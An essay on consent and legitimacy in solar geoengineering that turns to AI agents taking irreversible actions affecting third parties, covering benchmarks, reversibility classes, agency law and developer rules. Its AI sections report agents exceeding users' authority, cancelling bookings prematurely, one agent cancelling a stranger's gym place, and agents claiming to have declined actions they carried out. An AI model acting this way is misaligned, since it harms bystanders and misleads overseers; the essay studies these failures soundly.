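When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it sent sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. There the gas formed tiny droplets that reflected some sunlight back into space, and the Earth was slightly cooler for a year or two. Aircraft could release the same gas on purpose to cool the planet. According to *Solar radiation modification*, a 2025 briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, keeping the planet about 1°C cooler would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released.

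Winds would spread the particles around the globe, so no country could keep them out of its sky. A farmer who refused would get the same altered weather as a neighbour who agreed, and neither would know much beforehand about how it would change. Lazard explains in *Planetary Power* (2026) that climate models differ on whether some regions would get more or less rain. Some models show weaker monsoons in South and East Asia, according to *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 note from the UN Environment Programme.

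The farmer might not find out afterwards either. The Royal Society thinks it might take decades to detect the effect of spraying on surface temperatures with confidence, and longer for a single region than for the whole planet. A farmer would struggle to claim compensation for a ruined harvest if nobody could show that spraying ruined it.

The particles stay up for about a year, while much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. Spraying therefore has to continue for as long as people want the cooling, and has to increase if emissions continue. If it stopped, the climate would return to nearly its unsprayed state within ten to twenty years. If spraying had been offsetting 1°C of warming, the world would then warm by an average of 0.5 to 1°C per decade, roughly two to four times as fast as it is warming now, and many ecosystems could not adapt that quickly.

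A government could avoid the shock by phasing out the spraying slowly, but only if someone kept the programme running long enough to do so. Even a programme meant only to offset warming above 1.5°C might last more than a century. If it started in 2035, people in 2135 could still have to choose between continuing to spray, phasing it out slowly and stopping dangerously fast. Unlike volunteers in medical research, who can leave a trial at any time, people born into a spraying programme would never have agreed to it and could end it safely only by phasing it out.

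### From consent to legitimacy

In 1996, the philosopher Dale Jamieson argued that deliberate climate change would be permissible only if it was feasible, its consequences were reliably predictable, the result was better than the alternatives, and it did not seriously violate important ethical principles. These principles included democratic decision-making and a prohibition on irreversible environmental change. As Wong notes, Jamieson also worried that research could take money from other climate policies, and that people with an interest in the technology could push it from the laboratory into use. If he was right, asking for consent just before deployment would be too late.

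In 2009 Steve Rayner and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere drew up the Oxford Principles, five short rules for governing geoengineering. The second, on public participation, calls for researchers to notify, consult and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people their work affects. Because of the word "ideally", a team that consults everybody, is refused and goes ahead anyway has fallen short of the ideal but has not clearly broken the rule. Similarly, a project could go ahead after a refusal if the duty is only to seek the consent of Indigenous peoples, not to obtain it.

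In the same year, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer went further. Drawing on the ethics of medical research, they proposed that researchers get the consent of the global public, expressed through its governments, before starting any experiments. By 2013 they had abandoned this proposal and held that the medical model of informed consent does not fit geoengineering. They now considered decisions legitimate if they came from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights.

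The change made the standard easier to apply in principle, because an institution can make a decision that some people oppose. But no existing institution clearly meets it. The United Nations represents governments, including many that their citizens never chose, and nobody there has the authority to speak for people born in 2135. Wong adds that the new standard still relies on hypothetical or implied consent, since individuals never approve the decision itself.

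Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière thought the Oxford Principles were too weak, and in 2018 they proposed ten Tollgate Principles. These require decisions to come from bodies acting for people everywhere, later generations and the natural world. The people materially affected must be notified and consulted first, and decision makers must consider what those people say their interests and values are. The principles do not require everyone's consent. Gardiner has argued that justice and legitimacy are more central than consent, which normally can't justify some things, such as slavery.

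Gardiner and Obst (2026), in *Beware the Toll Dodgers*, defend the Tollgate Principles as "the price that must be paid" by anyone who claims to be ethically serious about solar geoengineering. But if no body can yet act for the whole world and its descendants, the principles work as a ban until somebody creates such a body. That may be the right result, and people who want a ban can argue for it directly. Anyone who instead defends the principles as conditions for going ahead should be able to describe who could meet them.

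### Which kind of democracy?

Critics often call stratospheric spraying undemocratic because people cannot opt out of it or directly control it. Wong finds that these critics assume only explicit consent counts, although implied or hypothetical consent might also count. They also assume a participatory or deliberative model of democracy, in which a decision is legitimate to the extent that the people subject to it accept it after taking part in real deliberation. In a representative democracy, voters choose people to decide for them and do not approve each decision.

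*Solar geoengineering and democracy* (2024) makes a similar objection. It identifies two assumptions behind the charge: that a technology has built-in political properties that determine how societies will use it, and that deliberative democracy offers the only valid standard.

These replies show that the lack of an opt-out doesn't settle whether a decision is legitimate. Citizens can't opt out of their central bank's interest rate, and few people think that makes it illegitimate. But the critics can rely on the weaker claim that representative democracy still requires representatives. A farmer in Mali has no vote for the government of a distant country that decides to spray, so that decision would fail the representative standard as well as the participatory one.

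Wong describes two ways to choose a model of consent. One is to defend a theory of democracy first and derive the kind of consent from it, which is clear but unlikely to persuade people who hold another theory. The other is to choose case by case, considering what the technology makes possible and what the people affected believe about politics. This could work well for a local project, but changing the stratosphere affects everyone, so the beliefs to be considered conflict, and whoever chooses the model has already made much of the decision.

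### The biodiversity decision of 2010

Governments first responded collectively in October 2010, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nagoya, Japan. Nearly every country belongs to this treaty, but the United States does not. The parties invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and people have properly considered its environmental and social risks. They made an exception for small studies in a controlled setting.

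The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), written by academics who campaign against the technology, calls this decision a de facto moratorium. The term slightly overstates what was agreed, because the parties only invited one another to hold back and set no penalty for anyone who didn't. They also emphasized science and risk, so a government could read the decision as allowing deployment once the evidence was good enough, even if the people living under the particles still objected.

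### The balloon that never flew

A few years later, Harvard scientists planned an experiment called SCoPEx. A balloon would carry instruments into the stratosphere, release up to two kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust, and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

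Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. They objected that the team had arranged a flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or the Swedish public, and that almost all the committee's members came from the United States. They also opposed the technology as dangerous and as a distraction from cutting emissions. The committee recommended delaying the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having released any particles.

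The Oxford Principles require researchers to consult those affected by "the research activities", and a balloon that releases nothing affects almost nobody. The Saami Council, however, was concerned about where the research might lead. *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses* includes a similar, earlier complaint from Ben Powless, a Mohawk representative of the Indigenous Environmental Network, that outsiders had used Indigenous peoples' bodies and lands to test new technologies for too long.

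The Saami Council had a good claim to be asked about a launch from its people's homeland. It is harder to say whether the council could also speak against the whole line of research, since scientists could study the same particles elsewhere and the results would matter to everyone. Similarly, Saami consent would have allowed one balloon launch but could not have authorised anyone to cool the planet.

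### Make Sunsets and Mexico

The American start-up Make Sunsets did not seek anyone's consent. In 2022 its founder, Luke Iseman, released balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and the company began selling "cooling credits" to customers who wanted to offset their emissions. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, so a few grams have no measurable effect.

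In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry objected that Make Sunsets had acted without giving notice or getting consent from the government or nearby communities. It warned that releasing particles for solar geoengineering could do harm, and more in some places than in others. Citing precaution, it announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments to protect communities and the environment. The company then launched balloons from Nevada.

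The warning about harm fits large-scale spraying better than the release of a few grams, but the complaint about consent applies to both. A guest needs permission to smoke in someone's house even if a single cigarette does little damage. But a state's control over its own territory doesn't protect its weather from launches across the border, since particles released into the stratosphere from Nevada would affect Mexicans about as much as particles released from Baja California.

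### The talks of 2024

At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024, governments considered a Swiss draft resolution asking for an expert group to examine the benefits and risks of solar geoengineering. African countries opposed it and called for a non-use agreement instead, with support from Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* (2025). Kerry, Gupta and Hughes, who support that call, write that the sponsors withdrew the draft when governments could not reach consensus. It was the second such resolution to fail, after one in 2019.

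The governments in Nairobi couldn't agree even on who should study solar geoengineering, though nobody there was asking for permission to spray. This was partly because many of the objectors saw an official study as a step towards use. The objectors blocked the expert group, but the need for consensus also blocked the non-use agreement they wanted. A rule that lets any large group of states block a decision protects those states only if nobody can act without that decision, and companies and individual governments can act without a UN resolution. UNEP's 2025 note found that there were still no agreed international norms or institutions for governing even the research.

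### More refusals and more money

Africa's environment ministers repeated their rejection of solar geoengineering in July 2025 and asked African countries to press for its non-use in all relevant negotiations. Campaigners count close to sixty countries in the Global South that have spoken out against it, including some of those most vulnerable to warming.

When the UN Environment Assembly met again in December 2025, nobody proposed a resolution on solar geoengineering. For *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, Hassan and Thompson (2025) spoke to campaigners, young people and officials there, and heard a wider range of views than the ministers' statements suggest. Some wanted a ban or a moratorium, while others were about as worried about a rushed decision as about dismissing the technology without understanding it. Many wanted to learn enough to judge for themselves. One said, "Not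 talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else."

Hassan and Thompson are right that a minister's refusal doesn't mean that everybody in the country refuses, though they work for an organisation that promotes deliberation about the technology, and a few conversations in Nairobi aren't a survey. Governments in the Global South also differ in their approaches. India's main policy think tank, NITI Aayog, set up a working group in 2026 to assess the risks and develop rules, as *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026) describes. India suffers extreme heatwaves and depends on the monsoon, so it could gain or lose a great deal from solar geoengineering.

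UNEP estimates that spending on solar geoengineering research rose from about $35 million in the five years to 2014 to more than $110 million in the five years to 2024, with over 98% going to institutions in high-income countries. Britain has authorised outdoor experiments, which the Planetary Security Initiative (2025) interprets as a sign that governments are becoming more willing to explore the technology. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles, which it hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). A government that bought the particles could consent only on its own behalf.

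Much of the discussion has also moved out of public view. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that two former government insiders told a workshop in September 2026 that American and European policymakers were considering the technology but weren't yet willing to say so publicly. The following month, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a closed three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention, which *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes as the field's hesitant coming-out party. Researchers and funders are entitled to meet in private, but if they settle the main options there, the public can comment only on what is left.

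Some refusals come from places with high greenhouse gas emissions. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or climate in 2024, and Florida followed in 2025. Some supporters of such bans believe that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues against these bans. In medicine, a refusal counts even when it rests on a mistake, because it protects the patient's own body. But a state ban also stops other people's research, so its supporters owe those people better reasons than a patient owes a doctor.

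### Participation without a decision

The UN Environment Programme's working paper *Solar Radiation Modification* (May 2026) found that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change. But it allowed for limited research under global oversight, with meaningful public engagement, especially among vulnerable and marginalised communities.

The Non-Use Agreement campaigners replied that participation is not consent, because consultation that doesn't bind decision makers still leaves power with a few capable states and their funders. They add that even real consent to a single project would not amount to collective control over a planetary one. Both points seem correct, and the Kiruna balloon illustrates the second.

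Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, who led the reply, goes further as lead author of a journal article described in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). She and her co-authors hold that precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable. They argue that nobody can get that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale use would reveal its effects on the climate, and by then people and ecosystems would already be living with them. They conclude that states should not allow solar geoengineering to be developed, tested outdoors or deployed.

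This is persuasive about deployment but less so about small experiments, which the Royal Society says pose extremely low environmental risks. The case against such experiments rests on Jamieson's worry that research builds momentum, a political claim that people can dispute without ignoring precaution.

The campaigners also reject the argument that experiments can be justified by weighing the risks of spraying against those of unmitigated warming. Yet they accept that a precautionary decision must weigh the advantages and disadvantages of both action and inaction, and inaction here means more warming. Their better point is that cutting emissions reduces the danger from warming without adding a new one. But cutting emissions would do little about the heat of the next twenty years, because temperatures would stay high for a long time even after emissions stopped.

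### Can a large emitter refuse?

Opponents of solar geoengineering usually argue that no state may alter everyone's weather without the agreement of other states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that others may override a refusal when those who refuse are primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis.

A man whose bonfire has set a street alight can't reasonably stop the fire brigade from driving through his fence, because he caused the danger and his neighbours' homes matter more than the fence. If a group of low-lying island states wanted to cool the planet, the same argument would have real force against a large oil producer that objected because it liked the present climate.

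So far, governments of countries with low emissions have led the opposition. African countries together produce only about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and Vanuatu's share is tiny. The principle doesn't take away these governments' authority to refuse, and it would weaken the objections of the United States far more than those of Mali.

Solar geoengineering would affect every country, not only those that have lost their say. Even if every large emitter forfeited its right to refuse, small emitters would keep theirs. The forfeiture argument can therefore remove some of the objections, but it can't justify global cooling on its own.

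It is also unclear what makes a country a primary contributor. India is the world's third-largest emitter of carbon dioxide today, but its emissions per person are well below the world average and its share of past emissions is small. It would lose its say if the measure were current total emissions, but would probably keep it under either of the other two. Within a country, a child or a poor tenant may have caused hardly any emissions, so the grounds for overriding a government's refusal don't apply to all its citizens.

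A large emitter could owe compensation for harm from solar geoengineering and still have a say in whether it happens. Willners (2026), in *The Liability of Greenhouse Gas Emitters for Harm Due to Solar Geoengineering*, argues that emitters who do not spray may still have to compensate people harmed by someone else's spraying, since their emissions contributed to the circumstances that led to it. This seems fairer than denying emitters a say, because it makes them pay for the danger they helped create without assuming that whoever wants to spray is right. But payment still depends on showing that spraying caused the loss.

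### Climate change was imposed too

Supporters of research answer the demand for consent more broadly by pointing out that nobody asked the farmer before power stations and cars abroad began changing the climate. They argue that refusing to spray therefore doesn't give the farmer a climate that anyone agreed to, and may leave the farmer with worse heat than spraying would.

Joshua Horton and David Keith make a version of this argument in a passage that Whyte quotes in *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses*. They think there is a prima facie duty to research solar geoengineering for the sake of developing countries, because it seems the most effective practical way to reduce near-term damage that will hurt those countries most. They argue that stopping the research could leave the poor suffering the most from the industrialisation of the rich.

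The reply shows that doing nothing isn't neutral. People who block cooling also help decide what weather others live with, and they should answer for it. But an earlier wrong doesn't mean that people have consented to a later act. If a factory has poisoned a village's well, the factory's owner may not give the villagers an antidote against their will, even if it would probably work. The owner should pay for treatment and let the villagers choose whether to take it.

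The comparison with an antidote fails because each villager can choose whether to take one, while everyone must live with the same climate whether or not they want the cooling. The wishes of the people whom warming harms most should therefore count heavily, whether they favor solar geoengineering or oppose it. At present, most of their governments that have taken a position oppose it. Whyte discusses interviews in Alaska, Kenya and the Solomon Islands in which members of vulnerable populations gave varied answers about the technology but worried most that it could further erode their already weakened self-determination. Horton and Keith's argument would be much stronger if such people were running the research and could end it.

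### What carries over to other technologies

In these cases, someone who could refuse was far easier to find than someone who could agree. An advisory committee, an environment ministry and a group of states each stopped something, but none could have approved global cooling on behalf of everyone affected. The same will be true of any technology that affects every country. Unless other governments agree to respect a refusal, the project may also just move elsewhere, as Make Sunsets did.

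People also object to harmless trials because of what might follow them. Developers of other technologies should expect this, and can reduce the problem by saying beforehand who will decide on the next step and what would make them stop. Agreement to a trial would then have a clearer meaning, though it still wouldn't cover the next step.

The need for constant upkeep is more specific to solar geoengineering. Later generations can end the spraying, even if ending it quickly would hurt them. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild species, could keep spreading after everyone had stopped supporting it, so the decision before the first release matters even more.

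Solar geoengineering would also be harder to hide than a dangerous technology that a company develops inside a building. The Royal Society expects that instruments could detect stratospheric particles within days, so other countries would have some chance to object before a spraying programme grew large. Outsiders would get no such warning about the company's work, so they couldn't refuse it.

The argument that climate change was also imposed on people applies only to technologies that relieve a harm other people have caused. It doesn't support releasing a new technology merely because it would be useful or profitable, since there is no earlier imposition for that technology to help correct.

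## Whom do AI agents ask before acting irreversibly?

An AI agent can cancel a stranger's booking in less than a second, before any advisory committee or environment ministry could object. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, to approve a risky step before taking it. In the case of the full flight, the principal is the traveller who wants the seat.

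Asking the traveller works well when the traveller is the one who could lose. If the agent wants approval to spend $900 or give up a ticket the traveller already holds, the traveller knows what that is worth and can refuse. But if the agent is about to cancel somebody else's ticket, the traveller gains by saying yes and has no right to consent for that person.

### Measuring what an agent can no longer undo

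An agent can pause before irreversible steps only if something identifies them. One early method was relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They trained agents with rewards and subtracted a penalty whenever an action put other situations out of the agent's reach.

Let *s* be the situation after the action and *s*′ the situation if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to some other situation *x*, from 1 if it can get there at once to 0 if it never can. With *N* possible situations, the penalty is

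*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Taking the maximum with zero keeps new possibilities from making up for lost ones. The agent's reward then falls by *d* times β, a number the designer chooses.

Suppose only two situations matter, one where the passenger has the seat and one where the traveller does. If the agent does nothing, it can still bring about either. If it cancels the passenger's booking and can't restore it, it can bring about only the second, so *d* = ½ × (1 + 0) = ½. With β set at 10, the penalty is 5. The agent will therefore cancel the booking if getting the seat earns it a reward of 8, but not if the reward is 3.

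The comparison with doing nothing matters because the world also changes without the agent. In one of the simulations, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a customer who would eat it. Eating sushi is irreversible, so an agent that tried to preserve every outcome possible at the start would take the dish away. Comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent removes that incentive.

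The formula doesn't account for whose consent is needed or whether the agent obtained it, though. The penalty would be the same if the agent cancelled the traveller's own spare ticket, which the traveller could simply have agreed to. If the agent could rebook the passenger later, the penalty would almost disappear, even though nobody had asked the passenger. The formula also sums over every possible situation, which is manageable in a small simulated world but not on the internet.

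### The five Reversibility Classes

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published a more practical scheme. People declare in advance how reversible each software tool is, and a program checks the declaration before an agent uses the tool. This replaces calculating what the agent could still reach. The table gives their five classes and suggested policies, with an invented airline example for each.

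| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act | Look up the seat map |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private itinerary after saving a copy |
| R2 | A further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Buy a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
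| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Cancel a booking that only airline staff can restore |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit approval | Send a passport number to a stranger |

An actor can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the actor can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An agent could save the passenger's name and seat number before cancelling. But it probably couldn't rebook the passenger without the airline's help, and the passenger might read the cancellation notice and buy another ticket.

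Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers and put 115 of them in R4, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of those that change anything. They rated each tool by its broadest possible effect unless a rule identified a safer use, so the figures don't show how often agents act irreversibly.

Waghmare and Sufi also compared their classes with existing labels. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's maker label it as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own classification for 118. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the existing labels would have gone ahead where the new classes required approval. For another 41, it would have asked for approval unnecessarily. The labels cannot express that an effect is reversible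 but that reversing it has drawbacks, so the translation never produced R2, the class for such effects.

These disagreements don't show which labels are right. AI systems helped draft the classes, and only one person, Sufi, reviewed a sample. He mostly approved ratings an AI system had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more cautious. Waghmare and Sufi accept that this is not independent confirmation and that they haven't shown that the scheme reduces harm in real use.

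The bigger problem for someone outside the arrangement is who decides whether the recovery is good enough. An effect counts as R2 if the party whose authority the agent is using accepts the substitute. If the airline can move the bumped passenger to tomorrow's flight for $200, the traveller may accept that even if the passenger doesn't. Even in R4, the traveller can approve the action. Waghmare and Sufi say, however, that reversibility can't replace separate checks on authority and severity, so a developer who used the classes alone would be misusing them.

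Undoing an action can also hurt someone new. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits every time. A more careful method kept edits made outside the paragraph being restored and left any other conflict for a person to resolve. The same problem arises when a traveller gives back a seat that first belonged to another passenger. If the airline has already promised the seat to a third customer, returning it to the original passenger means bumping that customer.

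### Do agents stop in time?

A correct label doesn't help if the agent goes ahead before checking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces and services. The agent should act in the first task of each pair. The second contains a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory record, that makes acting wrong. The agent passes only if it acts in the first and refuses or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

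The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models completed about 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back from only 59% of those they shouldn't have done. They were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only asked for information.

In 115 runs, the agent carried out the critical action and then told the user that it had declined. In a related case, the user asked to cancel one flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the old flight before pointing out the contradiction, which could leave the user with no flight.

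Developers have since released newer models, whose scores may be quite different. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models on a different question, whether agents stay within what the user has authorised. Across 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3, and giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

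Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may have reduced overstepping, or the more cautious agents may have asked more often. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went beyond the original instructions, whereas a real traveller might well agree to take a stranger's seat.

In both tests, the person to consult is the principal. In the flight example from Liu and colleagues, the user who gave the instructions is also the person left stranded. An agent that checked every doubtful step with its user could score 100% and still cancel a stranger's booking whenever the user approved.

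### What the affected person can find out

A passenger who arrives at the airport and finds their booking gone may not know that an AI agent was involved. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo looked at how well public documents cover such people. They examined 63 items, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

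Of the 63 items, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties. Only two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described a way for someone to challenge an action, though it was about the design of AI systems in general, not agents. By contrast, 37 clearly described how the system monitors or records what an agent does. Developers can use such records to find out why a passenger's booking disappeared, but the passenger usually can't see them.

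These figures don't show how many companies have a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in detail, and one person did the main coding. Researchers writing about planning also have little reason to describe a company's help desk. Still, a passenger can only use a procedure they know about, so poor public information is a problem even if a good procedure exists.

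Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action a reference number and telling the people it affects what happened, who is responsible and how to object. The passenger wouldn't need to see the traveller's whole conversation with the agent, which could contain private information. This notice would make it easier to get a seat back before departure, but it can protect people from an irreversible loss only if it comes before the action.

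### What agency law gives third parties

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with the human agents that American agency law covers, such as an employee who buys supplies for a company. Under that law, a human agent has the authority to do what the principal asked and what the agent can reasonably take the request to include. The law also protects third parties, whom computer scientists have mostly left out of their idea of an agent.

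An airline that sells a ticket to a traveller's human agent would have several protections. If the traveller had made the agent appear to have authority, the airline could hold the traveller to the purchase. If the agent hid that they were buying for someone else, the airline could treat the agent as the buyer and sue for payment. And if the airline lost money because the agent exceeded their authority, it could sue the agent for the loss.

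A court can't fine a piece of software or make it pay damages, so some of these protections depend on holding a person or company liable. Riedl and Desai suggest that courts might hold developers liable if their agents conceal whom they work for, and they recommend training agents to disclose this.

None of this helps the passenger much, who never dealt with the agent. The rules that Riedl and Desai describe protect people on the other side of a transaction, because trade would suffer if sellers couldn't trust a buyer's representative. A bank may reverse the traveller's payment if the agent bought the wrong ticket, but that wouldn't put the passenger back on the plane. The passenger would have to rely on other law, for example by claiming against the airline for breach of contract or against the traveller for negligence. Such claims can bring money, but usually long after the flight.

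Agency law also requires loyalty, meaning that the agent must act for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai want AI agents to be loyal too, except where that would break the law. Loyalty would stop a booking service from secretly steering customers to expensive flights. But it gives an agent no reason to avoid harming strangers, so only the legal exception protects them. That exception may be enough to stop an agent from exploiting a fault in an airline's system to cancel a ticket. It helps less when an action is lawful but unfair, or when the law is unclear and the agent has a second to decide.

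### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

Developers can set rules where the law has none. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values behind the revision, under which minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

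Both values count against cancelling the passenger's booking, but an agent can consider someone's circumstances without asking them anything. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also told models to ask clarifying questions, in case they had misunderstood what the user wanted. That reason doesn't apply when a traveller has made it very clear that they want the seat.

According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the revision also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The change seems sensible for the user's own property, since people may decide they don't mind a mess in their own files. But if the user overrides the principle, the passenger's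 protection depends on the Spec's other rules, including those against breaking the law.

A new root-level rule in OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This is relevant to the gym booking, where the agent tested a weakness in the system by cancelling a real person's place. However, Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

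Microsoft's draft code of conduct, released in September 2026, is mainly about human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code bans certain actions and that Microsoft has invited comments on it. Under the code, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026).

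If a rule forbade cancelling other people's bookings, that last requirement would mean the agent had to tell the traveller that it couldn't get a seat on the full flight. If there were no such rule and the airline's system allowed the cancellation, the agent wouldn't be working around any restriction, so the requirement wouldn't protect the passenger who held the booking. Human control doesn't protect the passenger either when the human in control is the traveller. OpenAI's values apply more directly to the passenger, but they leave more to the model's judgement, and the test results above are a reason to be careful about relying on that judgement.

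### More approval requests, or fewer?

If developers make agents ask about everything, people tend to stop reading the requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs by an older model. The system would have paused 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent had succeeded would have finished without a pause.

Extra requests can therefore make people less safe. Suppose a system asks for approval only before the most dangerous steps, which include half of all harmful actions. Its user, who rarely sees a request, correctly refuses 90% of those, stopping 45% of all harmful actions. If the system asked before every step, the user would have a chance to refuse every harmful action but, wearied by the requests, might refuse only 30% of them.

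Shi and DiFranzo recommend that an agent pause just before a step that is hard to undo and show the user exactly what will change and whom it affects. A traveller who reads that the agent will remove a named passenger from seat 14C is more likely to object than one who is asked for permission to continue. But even a traveller who reads the whole message is still deciding for that passenger.

An agent shouldn't ask its user to approve an action that the user has no right to authorise. If a flight is full, for example, a traveller can't authorise the agent to cancel another passenger's booking. Asking would waste the traveller's attention, and the traveller might say yes, which the agent would be wrong to act on. The agent should leave the booking alone and report that the flight is full.

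An agent doesn't need permission from everyone its action disappoints. If it buys the last unsold seat on a flight, someone else may be unable to take that flight, but nobody had a claim to the seat.

If the traveller badly needs to fly, the agent can ask the airline to find a volunteer, as airlines already do on overbooked flights, usually by offering money. The airline knows who holds each seat and how to reach them. The agent usually doesn't know this, and perhaps shouldn't. The gym could similarly forward a request to swap places, and change the booking only after the member had logged in and agreed. It should in any case have checked who was cancelling whose reservation, which would have protected its members from any company's agent.

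Outsiders can get tired of requests too. If 20 people on a waiting list each have an agent that writes to all 30 members of a class, each member will receive 20 messages. A gym could let members choose whether to receive such requests, and treat silence as a refusal. An agent might also predict which members would agree, but the prediction would only help it decide whom to ask.

Often there is no airline or gym that can pass the question on to the people affected. If a user tells an agent to publish a holiday photograph, the friends in it are easy to ask, but nobody may know the stranger in the background. The agent can't recall the photograph once other people have copied it, but it can crop the stranger out before publishing, which is much easier than finding them.

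## Can an AI work out what absent people would agree to?

An agent that can't find the stranger in a photograph might still try to predict what the stranger would say. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should make such predictions when they can't gather everyone a decision affects. The paper starts from contractualism in a broad sense, the idea that people should settle conflicts in the way they would agree to under fair conditions. Reaching real agreement takes a lot of time and resources, so people use shortcuts. Resource-Rational Contractualism proposes that AI systems do the same, choosing the shortcut that gives the best result for the time and resources it uses.

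One shortcut is to simulate a negotiation by modelling what each affected person wants and working out what deal they would make. Imagining what would happen if everybody acted the same way takes less computation, and following a rule takes the least. Levine and colleagues treat rules as the stored results of earlier bargains, and give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a loud New Year's Eve party, a system with this information could infer that the ban no longer serves its purpose that night. But simulation is meant for cases where people haven't agreed, unlike these neighbours.

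### The Nash product

Levine and colleagues suggest scoring an agreement by its Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. Let Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) be how much person *i* gains from arrangement *x* compared with no agreement. For *N* people, the score is

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*_N(*x*).

Suppose the traveller on the full flight and the passenger in seat 14C could make either of two deals. In the first, each gains 4. In the second, the traveller gains 9 and the passenger gains 1. The second deal has the larger total gain, 10 compared with 8, but the first has the larger Nash product, which is the two gains multiplied together, 16 compared with 9. Maximising the Nash product therefore means choosing the more even deal.

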